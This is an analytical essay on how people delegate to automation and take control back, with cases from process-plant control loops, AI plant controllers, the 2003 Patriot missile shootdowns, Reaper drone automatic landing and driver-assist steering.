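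Automation can also deteriorate without a breakdown. A predictive controller's model becomes less accurate as equipment ages and raw materials change. According to the trade magazine Control Global, about 65% of advanced control projects are switched off in their second or third year if owners neglect to maintain the models. The failure is the owners' neglect, since switching off a controller with an outdated model is sensible.

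### Has the share in manual fallen?

Discussions usually start with a 1993 article by David Ender, president of the company Techmation, who put the share of controllers in manual at more than 30%. Ender drew on projects at hundreds of plants, but Nash, president of Control Station, considers the finding anecdotal because plants then lacked the tools to analyse large numbers of loops systematically. Nash used data from 116 plants that run Control Station's monitoring software. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) repeats a 2015 estimate by Starr. Valmet, which supplies equipment and automation to paper mills, offers its own estimate of what an audit will typically find.

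| Source | What counted | Share of controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Ender, 1993 | In manual instead of automatic | More than 30% |
| Desborough and Miller, around 2000 | In manual or stuck at a limit for over 30% of the data | 36% |
| Starr, 2015 | In manual | 30%, plus 15% with output out of range |
| Nash, 2020 | Out of normal mode most of the time | 14%, plus 5% occasionally |
| Valmet, undated | In manual, bypass or override | 20–30%, and under 10% at the best plants |

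Nash reads the 14% as a sign of real progress. Better control systems may well have reduced manual operation, and the share of loops in manual has probably fallen at well-run plants, but the figures can't establish a trend for the whole industry. A loop that spends 40% of its time in manual would count towards Desborough and Miller's 36% but not towards Nash's 14%. Nash's figure also covers any departure from a loop's normal mode, including a step down from predictive control to plain automatic. Plants that pay for monitoring software probably look after their loops better than most. The recurring 30% is no more reliable, because vendors may just have kept repeating a memorable number.

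Predictive and other advanced controllers show less sign of progress. In McKinsey's *Using AI to accelerate process optimization* (2024), 34% of the plants assessed had advanced control on their crucial units, and those plants used it for only 63% of the available time or capacity. That is not obviously an improvement on the situation more than twenty years earlier, when Honeywell found 30% of predictive controllers inoperative.

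A more basic weakness of all these audits is that they record a controller's mode but not the reason for it. The "service factor" that Sullivan describes is the average of a week of readings taken every minute, each scored one if the controller is in automatic and connected to the process, and zero otherwise. A start-up controller working as intended may score 20%, and so may a controller that operators have given up on. The mode can also overstate how much of the control is automatic. Some operators keep changing the setpoint to speed up the controller's response, so they are partly controlling the process by hand while the log shows "automatic". Sullivan recommends talking to operators on several shifts, because different shifts handle the same problem differently.

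A snapshot also doesn't show how long each loop has been in manual. The same 30% could be loops that have been in manual for ten years or a changing set that each spend a week in it. To test whether people leave loops in manual after the cause has gone, someone would have to match the control system's record of mode changes with the dates of faults and repairs.

### AI control of plants

Recent AI controllers have moved at least one process out of manual control. At a Japanese chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials, experienced operators had to set a distillation column's valves by hand because neither PID nor existing advanced control could manage the column, according to the companies' announcement, carried by Electronics Era. In 2022, the plant put two valves under a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own trial actions. The controller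 ran for 35 days at first and then for most of a year. Yokogawa, which developed it, announced that the plant had formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023) and later described its use there as routine. In November 2026, Yokogawa made AI control a standard function of its main plant control system, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), which puts the steam saving at 40% compared with manual operation.

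Operators still reject some AI controllers that pass their tests. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe a system that their company, Liveline Technologies, runs in car-parts factories. It trains several control policies for each product, scores them and installs the best. Half the score's weight is a penalty for settings that differ from those operators normally use. When the company removed this penalty at one factory for six months, operators overrode 23% of the policies (three or four of only 15), although all of them had met the thresholds for accuracy and process stability. The operators may have noticed problems that the tests missed.

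The penalty limits the AI in advance, much as an operator does by clamping a predictive controller, and it may rule out some better but unfamiliar settings. The AI policies still kept the process 10–25% more stable than well-tuned PID control, by the company's own measurements. When operators override a policy, a PID controller already running in parallel takes over immediately, so they don't have to run the line by hand.

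## The Patriot missile system after its 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns

Patriot batteries are part of the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Unlike the operators in the car-parts factories, their crews have no simpler controller to fall back on, and people are too slow to intercept a ballistic missile by hand. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The US Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire.

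Much of the public account comes from Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and assessed the shootdowns for the Army. He had also warned against the system's automatic mode in 1992, so he had some stake in being proved right. British and American inquiries support his conclusions about training and trust but leave more doubt about how much the automatic mode was to blame.

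### Two firing modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer classifies each object the radar tracks by its speed, its path and whether it answers a coded radio query known as IFF (identification friend or foe). In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats and ranks them, but fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. The two modes are roughly levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

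The two modes are one step apart on the scale but have very different origins. Semi-automatic mode was a modest advance on the Army's earlier air-defence systems. An engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few objects at that altitude could be confused with a missile, and commanders in a nuclear war would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

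Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence the computer's choices during an engagement. For example, a crew might want to let the computer fire at ballistic missiles by itself but require approval for anything near a route that returning aircraft use. Without such a setting, the crew has to watch every engagement and stop the bad ones in time.

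### From caution to reliance

Before the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, some officers wanted automatic to be the normal mode. But studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the algorithms were too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available from Safeguard and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

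During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because engagements with Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for a person to direct. This was sensible against Scuds. The Army came home very confident in the system, although analysts have disputed how many Scuds it hit and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley's 1992 paper on the risks persuaded nobody. Over the next decade, the Army cut the training of Patriot crews and staffed them with less experienced people, although Bainbridge had argued that highly automated systems may need more investment in training.

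The remaining training was narrow. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had atrophied. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, points out that by 2002 the Army's manual made automatic engagement the default.

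This was an unusually official drift towards full delegation, because the Army changed the rules and taught its crews to trust the result.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The object did not respond to the identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The Patriot missile killed both men in the Tornado.

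The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found a long list of contributory factors:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. A descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about.
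- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, so it had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

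If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Ministry of Defence describes the crew itself launching the missile at the Tornado, although Hawley comes close to blaming the automatic mode. (The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" only in the sense that it was cut off from headquarters.) *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. The Tornado shootdown was probably one of these incidents.

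If so, the approval step did very little, because the crew had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against and had learned to believe it. Hawley similarly writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The US military required "positive human control" over such systems, but in his experience people considered the requirement met if there was a "warm body" at the control station.

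Trusting the computer was also riskier than its accuracy would suggest, for the same reason that a good detector of rare faults gives many false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days of war, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. Even with only one million sightings, one fatal mistake in every 500,000 would produce two wrong engagements alongside the nine correct ones, as happened in the war.

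### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried an intermediate setting in which batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic. The computer could still track and select targets at full speed, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before any engagement.

This was a reasonable response to a failure. Commanders added a check and kept the automation they needed against ballistic missiles. In effect, the system now needed human approval to fire, instead of firing unless a human vetoed it. The problem was that the order giving this approval, "ready", would normally mean only to prepare.

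On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The tactical director there, the officer supervising the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to an aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

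The official account of the director's intentions differs slightly. In the summary of the military investigation quoted by NBC News, the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which sounds more like a decision to fire than a wish to get ready. If this is right, the confusion over the word "ready" mattered less than Hawley suggests.

On either version, another reason the second look failed is that the director seems to have had little to go on except the same false track the batteries were reporting. An extra person in the chain can catch a mistake only if they have other information or enough time to question what they are given, and the director had neither. The Defense Science Board found that air-defence systems were far worse at sharing and comparing their radar tracks than people tended to assume, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

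An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. In the end, a spokeswoman for US Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

The standby arrangement is poor evidence that intermediate settings can't work. It lasted less than two weeks, and commanders had to improvise it during the war because the system offered nothing suitable between its two modes. A fallback that crews had rehearsed, with an unmistakable order to fire, might have done better, although it would not have removed the false track.

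### The Air Force withdraws authority

Patriot units belong to the Army but operate under the control of the Air Force, which has to keep friendly aircraft and friendly missiles apart. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

On paper this was still partial delegation, because a machine proposed each shot and a person approved it. But that person was now further up the chain of command and often couldn't answer before a ballistic missile arrived. Hawley writes that the decision in essence took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries launched nothing more during the campaign, and luckily Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for them to intercept.

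The decision to take back control came from a superior organisation, not the Patriot crews, and that organisation faced different risks. A wrong shot could destroy an aircraft the Air Force was responsible for protecting, while an enemy missile that got through would most likely hit troops or bases on the ground. For that organisation, a ban may have been a reasonable bet for the rest of the war, since there were thousands of friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The same question of who bears which risk arises when companies restrict AI agents that their staff would happily keep using.

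The ban also produced no evidence of the harm it could do. If an Iraqi missile had got through while a battery waited for permission, the Air Force would have had a strong reason to loosen the rules. No such missile came, so the restriction seemed harmless, and the Air Force was stuck in much the same way as Lee and See's distrustful operator.

The Defense Science Board, a group of expert advisers, preferred a smaller step. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since eight of the nine engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, but it wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions. That would require new software, displays and training. The board also wanted the military to repair the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The U.S. Army said it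 had made changes to Patriot's hardware, software and procedures by December 2004.

### The position since 2003

In 2017, fourteen years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that control, once taken back, tends not to be given back, because by Hawley's own account the cause of the trouble had not gone away.

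The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to the firing decision, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and its personnel practices still moved operators on before they became really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. A commander who knew about these problems had reason to keep the restriction.

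Training may not fix all of the problem. The general who asked for Hawley's assessment described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley came to think it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. He did not conclude that the Army should give up automatic firing. A large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who check too much, and he regards excessive checking as the opposite error to trusting the system blindly.

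Current doctrine allows either strict or loose control over a battery's engagements. U.S. Air Force doctrine gives the area air defence commander the authority to identify and engage targets, which the commander may delegate to regional or sector commanders. It advises delegating to the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement and the commander's plans allow. The U.S. Army (2020) manual on air and missile defence likewise places control of the Army's fires under the joint force commander's directives and delegated authorities. A battery's freedom therefore depends on the theatre and the commander, who could widen or narrow it without any change in doctrine.

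Patriot batteries are firing in combat again, whatever limits on engagement authority remain. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* that an interceptor from a US-operated battery probably caused most of the damage from an explosion in a Bahraini neighbourhood on 9 March 2026. The explosion reportedly injured 32 people. The paper's evidence is largely video, satellite images and photographs of the damage, which can't show what mode the battery was in or who authorised the launch. By August, Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* was describing the largest air and missile defence fight in American history.

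### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system, which does a similar job from ships. The two systems offer nearly the same choices about firing, although Aegis is sometimes described as the more adjustable design. Its extra settings concern how the system identifies an object.

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify objects by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification |
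| Identify objects automatically | One automatic mode | Three functions that the crew can switch on separately or together: send IFF queries within a chosen area, assign identities, and remove false tracks |
| Pick targets for a person to engage | Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" |
| Fire unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" |

An Aegis crew can therefore let the computer send the IFF queries and still decide for itself what each object is. Both Patriot shootdowns began with a wrong identification, so finer control over that step might have helped, though it might have made no difference to a crew with a minute to decide and no other source of information.

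Kahn and colleagues put more weight on how the Army and Navy use their systems. The Army preferred automatic mode and trained its crews to trust it. The Navy involves several qualified sailors in identifying an object, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the IFF equipment may well be faulty.

The Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. More trust in the computer could have saved the passengers, unlike in the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado, which less trust might have prevented. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote was published three years after the Vincennes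 shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. Navy research on the incident also pointed to the design of the displays and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief.

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes a near miss, and says an early volley of drones and cruise missiles added to the crew's stress. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports the Navy investigation's finding that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the shootdown. Hawley had blamed inadequate training for the Patriot shootdowns two decades earlier, although Patriot had fewer settings than Aegis and the Army's attitude to automation was the opposite of the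 Navy's.

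## Landing and supervising military drones

The US Army had trusted Patriot's automatic mode more than the Navy trusted Aegis's, and it took a similar attitude to drones. In the 2000s, Army drones landed themselves with enlisted operators watching, while the Air Force had fully qualified pilots land its Predators by hand. The Air Force's larger drone, the Reaper, can now land itself, and the service plans to stop landing it manually.

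The Air Force had never let a machine land a Predator, so this is not a case of operators taking back control from automation. It is more useful for understanding why an organisation keeps a task manual when others have automated it, and what eventually leads it to automate the task too.

### Two ways to land

A Predator needed two crews. One sat near the runway and flew the take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and the other flew the rest of the mission from Nevada by satellite. The satellite link delayed signals in both directions, so a pilot in Nevada correcting for a gust just above the runway would be reacting to an old picture, and the correction would reach the aircraft late.

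Landing was hard even for pilots beside the runway. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009), the commander of the Air Force wing at Kandahar describes pilots typing commands on a keyboard with a view like "looking through a soda straw". The aircraft was very light at the end of a mission, and landing it in a crosswind was like flying a paper aeroplane.

The Army's system used a radar antenna on the ground to track a transponder on the drone. A computer then sent speed, pitch and roll commands to keep the drone on a safe path to the runway. If a gust pushed the drone too far off the path, the system broke off the landing, flew it around and tried again, so a bad approach didn't require anyone to take the controls. An executive at AAI, which supplied the Army's control stations, said the company's drones had flown over 100,000 missions with the system.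 The executive could recall very few landing incidents that it had caused.

### The 2009 criticism

In April 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing acquisition chief, complained that the Air Force had lost a third of all the Predators it had ever bought. According to the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, Young blamed a significant fraction of the losses on the ground control station or the pilot, and said the Army had lost "an insignificant fraction" of its drones. He had ordered the Air Force to adopt automatic landing as fast as possible. He expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to reduce Predator losses by 25%.

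*No Robot in the Loop Here!* (Christian, 2009) reports slightly different figures that Young's spokesman later sent to reporters. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in serious accidents. Human error accounted for 36% of these losses, and many of the errors were due to problems with the ground station. About 15% of the losses occurred during landing.

That is about ten aircraft lost in landing over 15 years. Defense Daily quotes Young as saying that automatic landing could probably have avoided a sixth of the losses, or about eleven aircraft, which would have meant preventing practically every landing accident. The case for automatic landing was still reasonable, since a Predator cost $3–4 million, but most of the losses had other causes.

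The comparison with the Army was weaker still. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that the spokesman had no Army data to compare. The Army's own version of the Predator, the Sky Warrior, was not yet ready for combat, so the Army's good record must have come largely from smaller drones such as the Shadow, which stayed within radio range of its control station. Rafnson, a student at the Air Force's staff college, argued in a 2010 paper that smaller drones also posed less risk to other aircraft, so their pilots did not need to be as qualified.

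Accident rates per flying hour don't settle the matter either. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) discusses a widely quoted comparison in which the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 hours in the five years to 2005, against 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft. But new types of aircraft generally have more accidents, and the Predator had flown about 141,000 hours in total by then, while the A-10 had flown more than 4 million. An Air Force commander later put the Predator's rate at about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours and falling, though around the same time the service doubled the repair cost at which an accident counted as serious, from $1 million to $2 million.

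In the studies that Jaussi and Hoffmann review, the share of accidents due to human error ranges from 42% to 79%, partly because the studies covered different years and aircraft, and one included near misses. Automatic landing did not eliminate accidents among the Army's drones. The Army acknowledges in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* that the rapid growth of its fleet of Shadows and Gray Eagles (the Sky Warrior's later name) "has come at a price, particularly with safety".

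### Pride and practical obstacles

Critics suspected the Air Force was protecting the status of its pilots. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* quotes an Army sergeant who flew drones in Iraq and thought the Air Force considered itself "the only branch qualified to fly aircraft". The sergeant resented being told that flying drones was like playing on an Xbox. Christian saw no good reason for manual landings and feared they were kept out of tradition.

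Professional identity is a plausible reason to keep manual control. If landing an aircraft is part of what makes someone a pilot, a machine that lands it better is a threat as well as a help. Bainbridge had made a similar link between the importance of skill and night-shift operators switching their plant to manual. But an Army sergeant and a frustrated blogger are not the best sources on Air Force officers' motives.

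The Air Force also had practical reasons for landing the Predator manually. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator, and that the one on the much larger Global Hawk was too heavy. The Pentagon had told the service to get as many drones as possible over Iraq and Afghanistan, and by 2009 it was keeping 35 patrols in the air at once. It had reduced landing accidents by sending crews to the war zone, where they didn't have to cope with the satellite delay.

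The Global Hawk is the best evidence against an explanation based on pride alone, since the Air Force was already letting that drone land itself. Identity may have made the service slower to look for a lighter system, but it evidently didn't rule out automatic landing.

### Automatic landing for the Reaper

The Air Force said in 2009 that it would eventually add automatic landing to its large drones. The manufacturer, General Atomics, reported completing 106 automatic landings of the Reaper in its own tests (*Predator B Demonstrates Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability*). The Air Force first landed a Reaper automatically on 7 August 2018 and made its first automatic take-off two days later, according to the company's announcement, *USAF Completes First Auto-Land Using MQ-9 BLOCK 5* (2018).

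In the more important tests, in July 2021, a crew in Nevada flew a Reaper by satellite to two bases in New Mexico, landed it and took off again. Earlier procedures had required someone to taxi the aircraft along the runway first and mark reference points for the landing system. This time the crews took the points from images, including pictures from the aircraft's camera. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* (2021) adds that the test squadron deliberately used pilots who had never landed a Reaper.

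On 3 August 2021, an ordinary attack squadron used the system for the first time, on a training flight. Automation had changed what crews needed to learn, but they still needed a lot of training. Bernard (2021), in *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability*, describes the training as significant, with hours of classes, a test, emergencies in a simulator and local flights.

By 2023, the Reaper school was certifying all its students on automatic landing in a simulator and planned to do the same in real flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Aircrew Evaluation Criteria* (2023) kept automatic landing as a separate certificate until the system was common enough to become part of the normal qualification. Squadron commanders could let crews certify for it in a simulator, but pilots had to demonstrate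 manual landings in a real aircraft.

The use of satellite landings has continued to spread. In December 2024, a crew in Florida landed a Reaper on a dirt strip in New Mexico, more than 1,100 miles away, and the Marine Corps trained with satellite landings in October 2025. Munguia reports in *SLR* that the Air Force intends to end all manual take-offs and landings but has not set a date.

### What changed the Air Force's mind

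A shortage of pilots seems to have led the US Air Force to plan automatic landings for its Reaper drones. Aviation Week's *In Reversal, USAF Plans Automatic Takeoffs, Landings For Reapers* attributes the decision to continuing problems with training and keeping drone pilots. Automatic landing removes one of the harder skills to teach and frees the people who would otherwise wait beside a runway for aircraft to return.

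The need to use distant airfields then gave the Air Force a stronger reason to adopt automatic landing. An autopilot can correct for a gust without waiting for a satellite signal, so a Reaper no longer needs a landing crew at the airfield where it lands. Visits to other airfields used to require about 55 people, but exercises have been run with 10. The Air Force wants to be able to spread its aircraft across many small bases in a war with China or Russia, which would be very difficult if each base needed its own pilots and control station.

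Better evidence about safety probably mattered least. Sanchez's *Untethered MQ-9 from Creech lands at Holloman* quotes an officer who calls automatic landing "more consistent and potentially more reliable than a pilot" and expects fewer accidents. But the same officer says the Reaper's accident rate was already the lowest among combat aircraft, so safety was much less pressing than it had been in 2009.

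The Air Force had also begun training drone pilots who had never flown a crewed aircraft. A squadron commander quoted by Air Forces Southern said this was possible because these pilots "will never come in contact with the Earth with the aircraft". A separate crew would do the landing. By the time automatic landing reached the squadrons, most Reaper crews had never landed a Reaper, so the system was taking over a skill they had never had. In John Lee's terms, they had little confidence in their own manual landing to weigh against their trust in the system.

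This also makes it harder to go back. During the 2021 test at Holloman, a local crew kept a direct radio link ready for emergencies, but the Air Force wants to do without such crews and their equipment. Munguia writes that the remote crew can still intervene immediately if something looks unsafe, but the satellite link delays that crew's commands, and most remote crews have no experience of landing. They may have to intervene by breaking off the approach and trying again, as the Army's system did on its own. That would be a sensible fallback as long as the automation still works.

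### One person supervising several vehicles

Landing is a short task with a clear result. A person supervising several vehicles has to divide their attention for much longer, and might want more help at some moments than at others.

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested whether software could decide when to help. Sixteen young adults ran five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions with one drone and one ground vehicle. They identified objects in the drone's pictures, dealt with obstacles in front of the ground vehicle, answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever a symbol on the map moved. In a preliminary experiment, participants noticed only 13% of the movements that happened while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing.

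The automation identified objects in the drone's pictures. In one condition it never came on, and in another it always came on halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software checked at the halfway point how many of the first four map changes the person had noticed, and turned the aid on only if the score was below 50%. The results for the second half, along with workload ratings for the mission, were:

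| Measure | No aid | Aid always on from halfway | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Help with one task clearly left people more attention for the others. Parasuraman and colleagues also credit the adaptive method with a further improvement, because people noticed about a third more changes than with the fixed aid and reported less workload. (The difference in answers to questions was not statistically significant.)

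The large difference between the adaptive and fixed conditions is hard to explain by adaptation to the individual, though. Each person flew four adaptive missions, 64 in all, and the software turned the aid on in 60 of them. It came on at the same point as in the fixed condition and stayed on until the end, so participants got almost exactly the same help in both conditions. The experiment is good evidence for the aid but poor evidence for letting software choose when to provide it. It also can't show whether people would have turned the aid off, because they had no switch.

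What a machine automates may matter more than when it automates it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe a simulation in which people matched units on a map with a computer aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some versions of the aid recommended choices, while another only listed the possible matches with relevant facts. When the recommendations were wrong, people's accuracy fell sharply, especially with the more reliable aid. Wrong information in the plain list did not cause such a drop, presumably because people still had to compare the options themselves. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore favour high automation for gathering and analysing information but only moderate automation for decisions, unless the machine is perfectly reliable.

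### Calling a play

A delegation interface lets the operator decide how much of a task to specify. The best-known version is Playbook, which Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman modeled on a sports team. A coach can call a named play without telling each player where to run, because the team already knows the plan. The coach can also change a detail for one player.

Suppose an operator with three drones calls a play named "search the valley". The software chooses the drones, their routes and their altitudes. The operator can accept this plan, or require the second drone to stay north of the river and leave the software to replan everything else or report that the search is now impossible. This lets the operator take control of the route without also having to manage the altitude, the timing and the other two drones.

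This is a much finer adjustment than the pasteurisation plant's on-off switches allowed, and it should make operators less tempted to return to full manual control after a small failure. But specifying details takes time, which a busy operator may not have. Designers also have to think of the plays in advance, and when none fits, the operator may have to go back to steering drones one at a time. In simulations with a team of robots, Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues (2005) found that a flexible delegation interface improved performance, but a laboratory game is only weak evidence that people would keep using the interface after a day when it worked badly.

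Automatic landing of the Reaper already resembles a very simple play. The crew commands the landing and supplies the runway reference points, and the aircraft flies the pattern. In 2023, one crew controlled three Reapers at once for about 30 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Off-Road Reaper*.

How many drones a person can supervise depends heavily on how much of the flying they delegate. Search (2026) estimates in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that one person can handle one drone when landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds when managing patrols in fixed areas. Those figures are a test pilot's judgement, and they assume that little goes wrong. At a 2018 workshop, the engineer Mary Cummings described a small experiment in which people supervised an Army drone through a computer. This helped them in normal conditions but slowed them down during a simulated accident,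 though they did no worse than with manual control (National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018)).

### Overriding an autonomous aircraft

Search, who used to evaluate Reaper pilots, was the first Air Force pilot to operate one of the service's new autonomous aircraft, which will accompany crewed fighters. Unlike a conventional autopilot, their software can choose actions that nobody specified in advance. On an early live flight in autumn 2025, the aircraft was supposed to stay inside an area at a set speed and altitude, but it made an inappropriate turn. Search ordered it onto a heading the team had planned beforehand.

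A person saw the machine make a bad decision and replaced only that decision. But the test team had prepared the heading and had an expert on call, while a pilot in combat may have neither. Search expects that, without better guidance, operators under stress will "throw out anything they don't understand", including some good decisions that look strange.

Search proposes training operators to calibrate their trust in the software. They would learn how reliable it is at each kind of task, as estimated from simulations, and judge a surprising action on its merits. This will be hard to do well, because an operator with a few seconds to spare can't easily tell a clever turn from a faulty one, and updates may change the software's reliability. The Air Force would also need to record which actions operators override and whether each override was right. Accounts of the Reaper's automatic landings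 describe successful tests and exercises but don't include an equivalent figure for how often crews step in.

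## Driver-assist systems and the driver's corrections

Crews rarely publish how often they override a drone, but researchers have recorded thousands of times car drivers overrode their automation. Most of these overrides were brief and had an ordinary cause, such as an approaching exit. In the one study that tracked use week by week, drivers used the automation about as much in the last weeks as in the first. In several studies, though, drivers changed how closely they watched it.

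Partial driving automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver is responsible for safety throughout and has to watch the road, because the car can drift out of its lane or fail to brake. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale it would be about 6 or 7, since the car acts without waiting for the driver's approval and the driver can overrule it.

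### Sharing the wheel or switching off

Suppose a driver is overtaking a lorry and wants to move half a metre away from it without leaving the lane. In some cars, lane centring stays on during this move. The driver and the steering motor both turn the wheel, and the driver can feel the motor's gentle pull towards the centre. Once past the lorry, the driver relaxes and the car moves back to the centre. In other cars, the same movement switches lane centring off, and the driver must steer alone until it comes on again.

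Sheridan and Verplank called the first arrangement shared control and the second traded control. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is a debate among its three authors about which is better for cars. Abbink argues for sharing, because a driver who is already steering can catch the automation's mistakes, while one who only watches may lose track of the road, as Bainbridge warned. The evidence against sharing includes an earlier review by de Winter and Dodou, which found that shared steering performed only slightly better than manual driving. Abbink replies that sharing is meant to keep drivers involved, not to improve performance. The three eventually agree that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones. Few experiments have compared the two directly, so this is closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

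Carmakers also have a reason to switch lane centring off. If it stays on, the driver may think it is off and be surprised when the wheel moves. This is called mode confusion, and handing full control back to the driver is supposed to prevent it.

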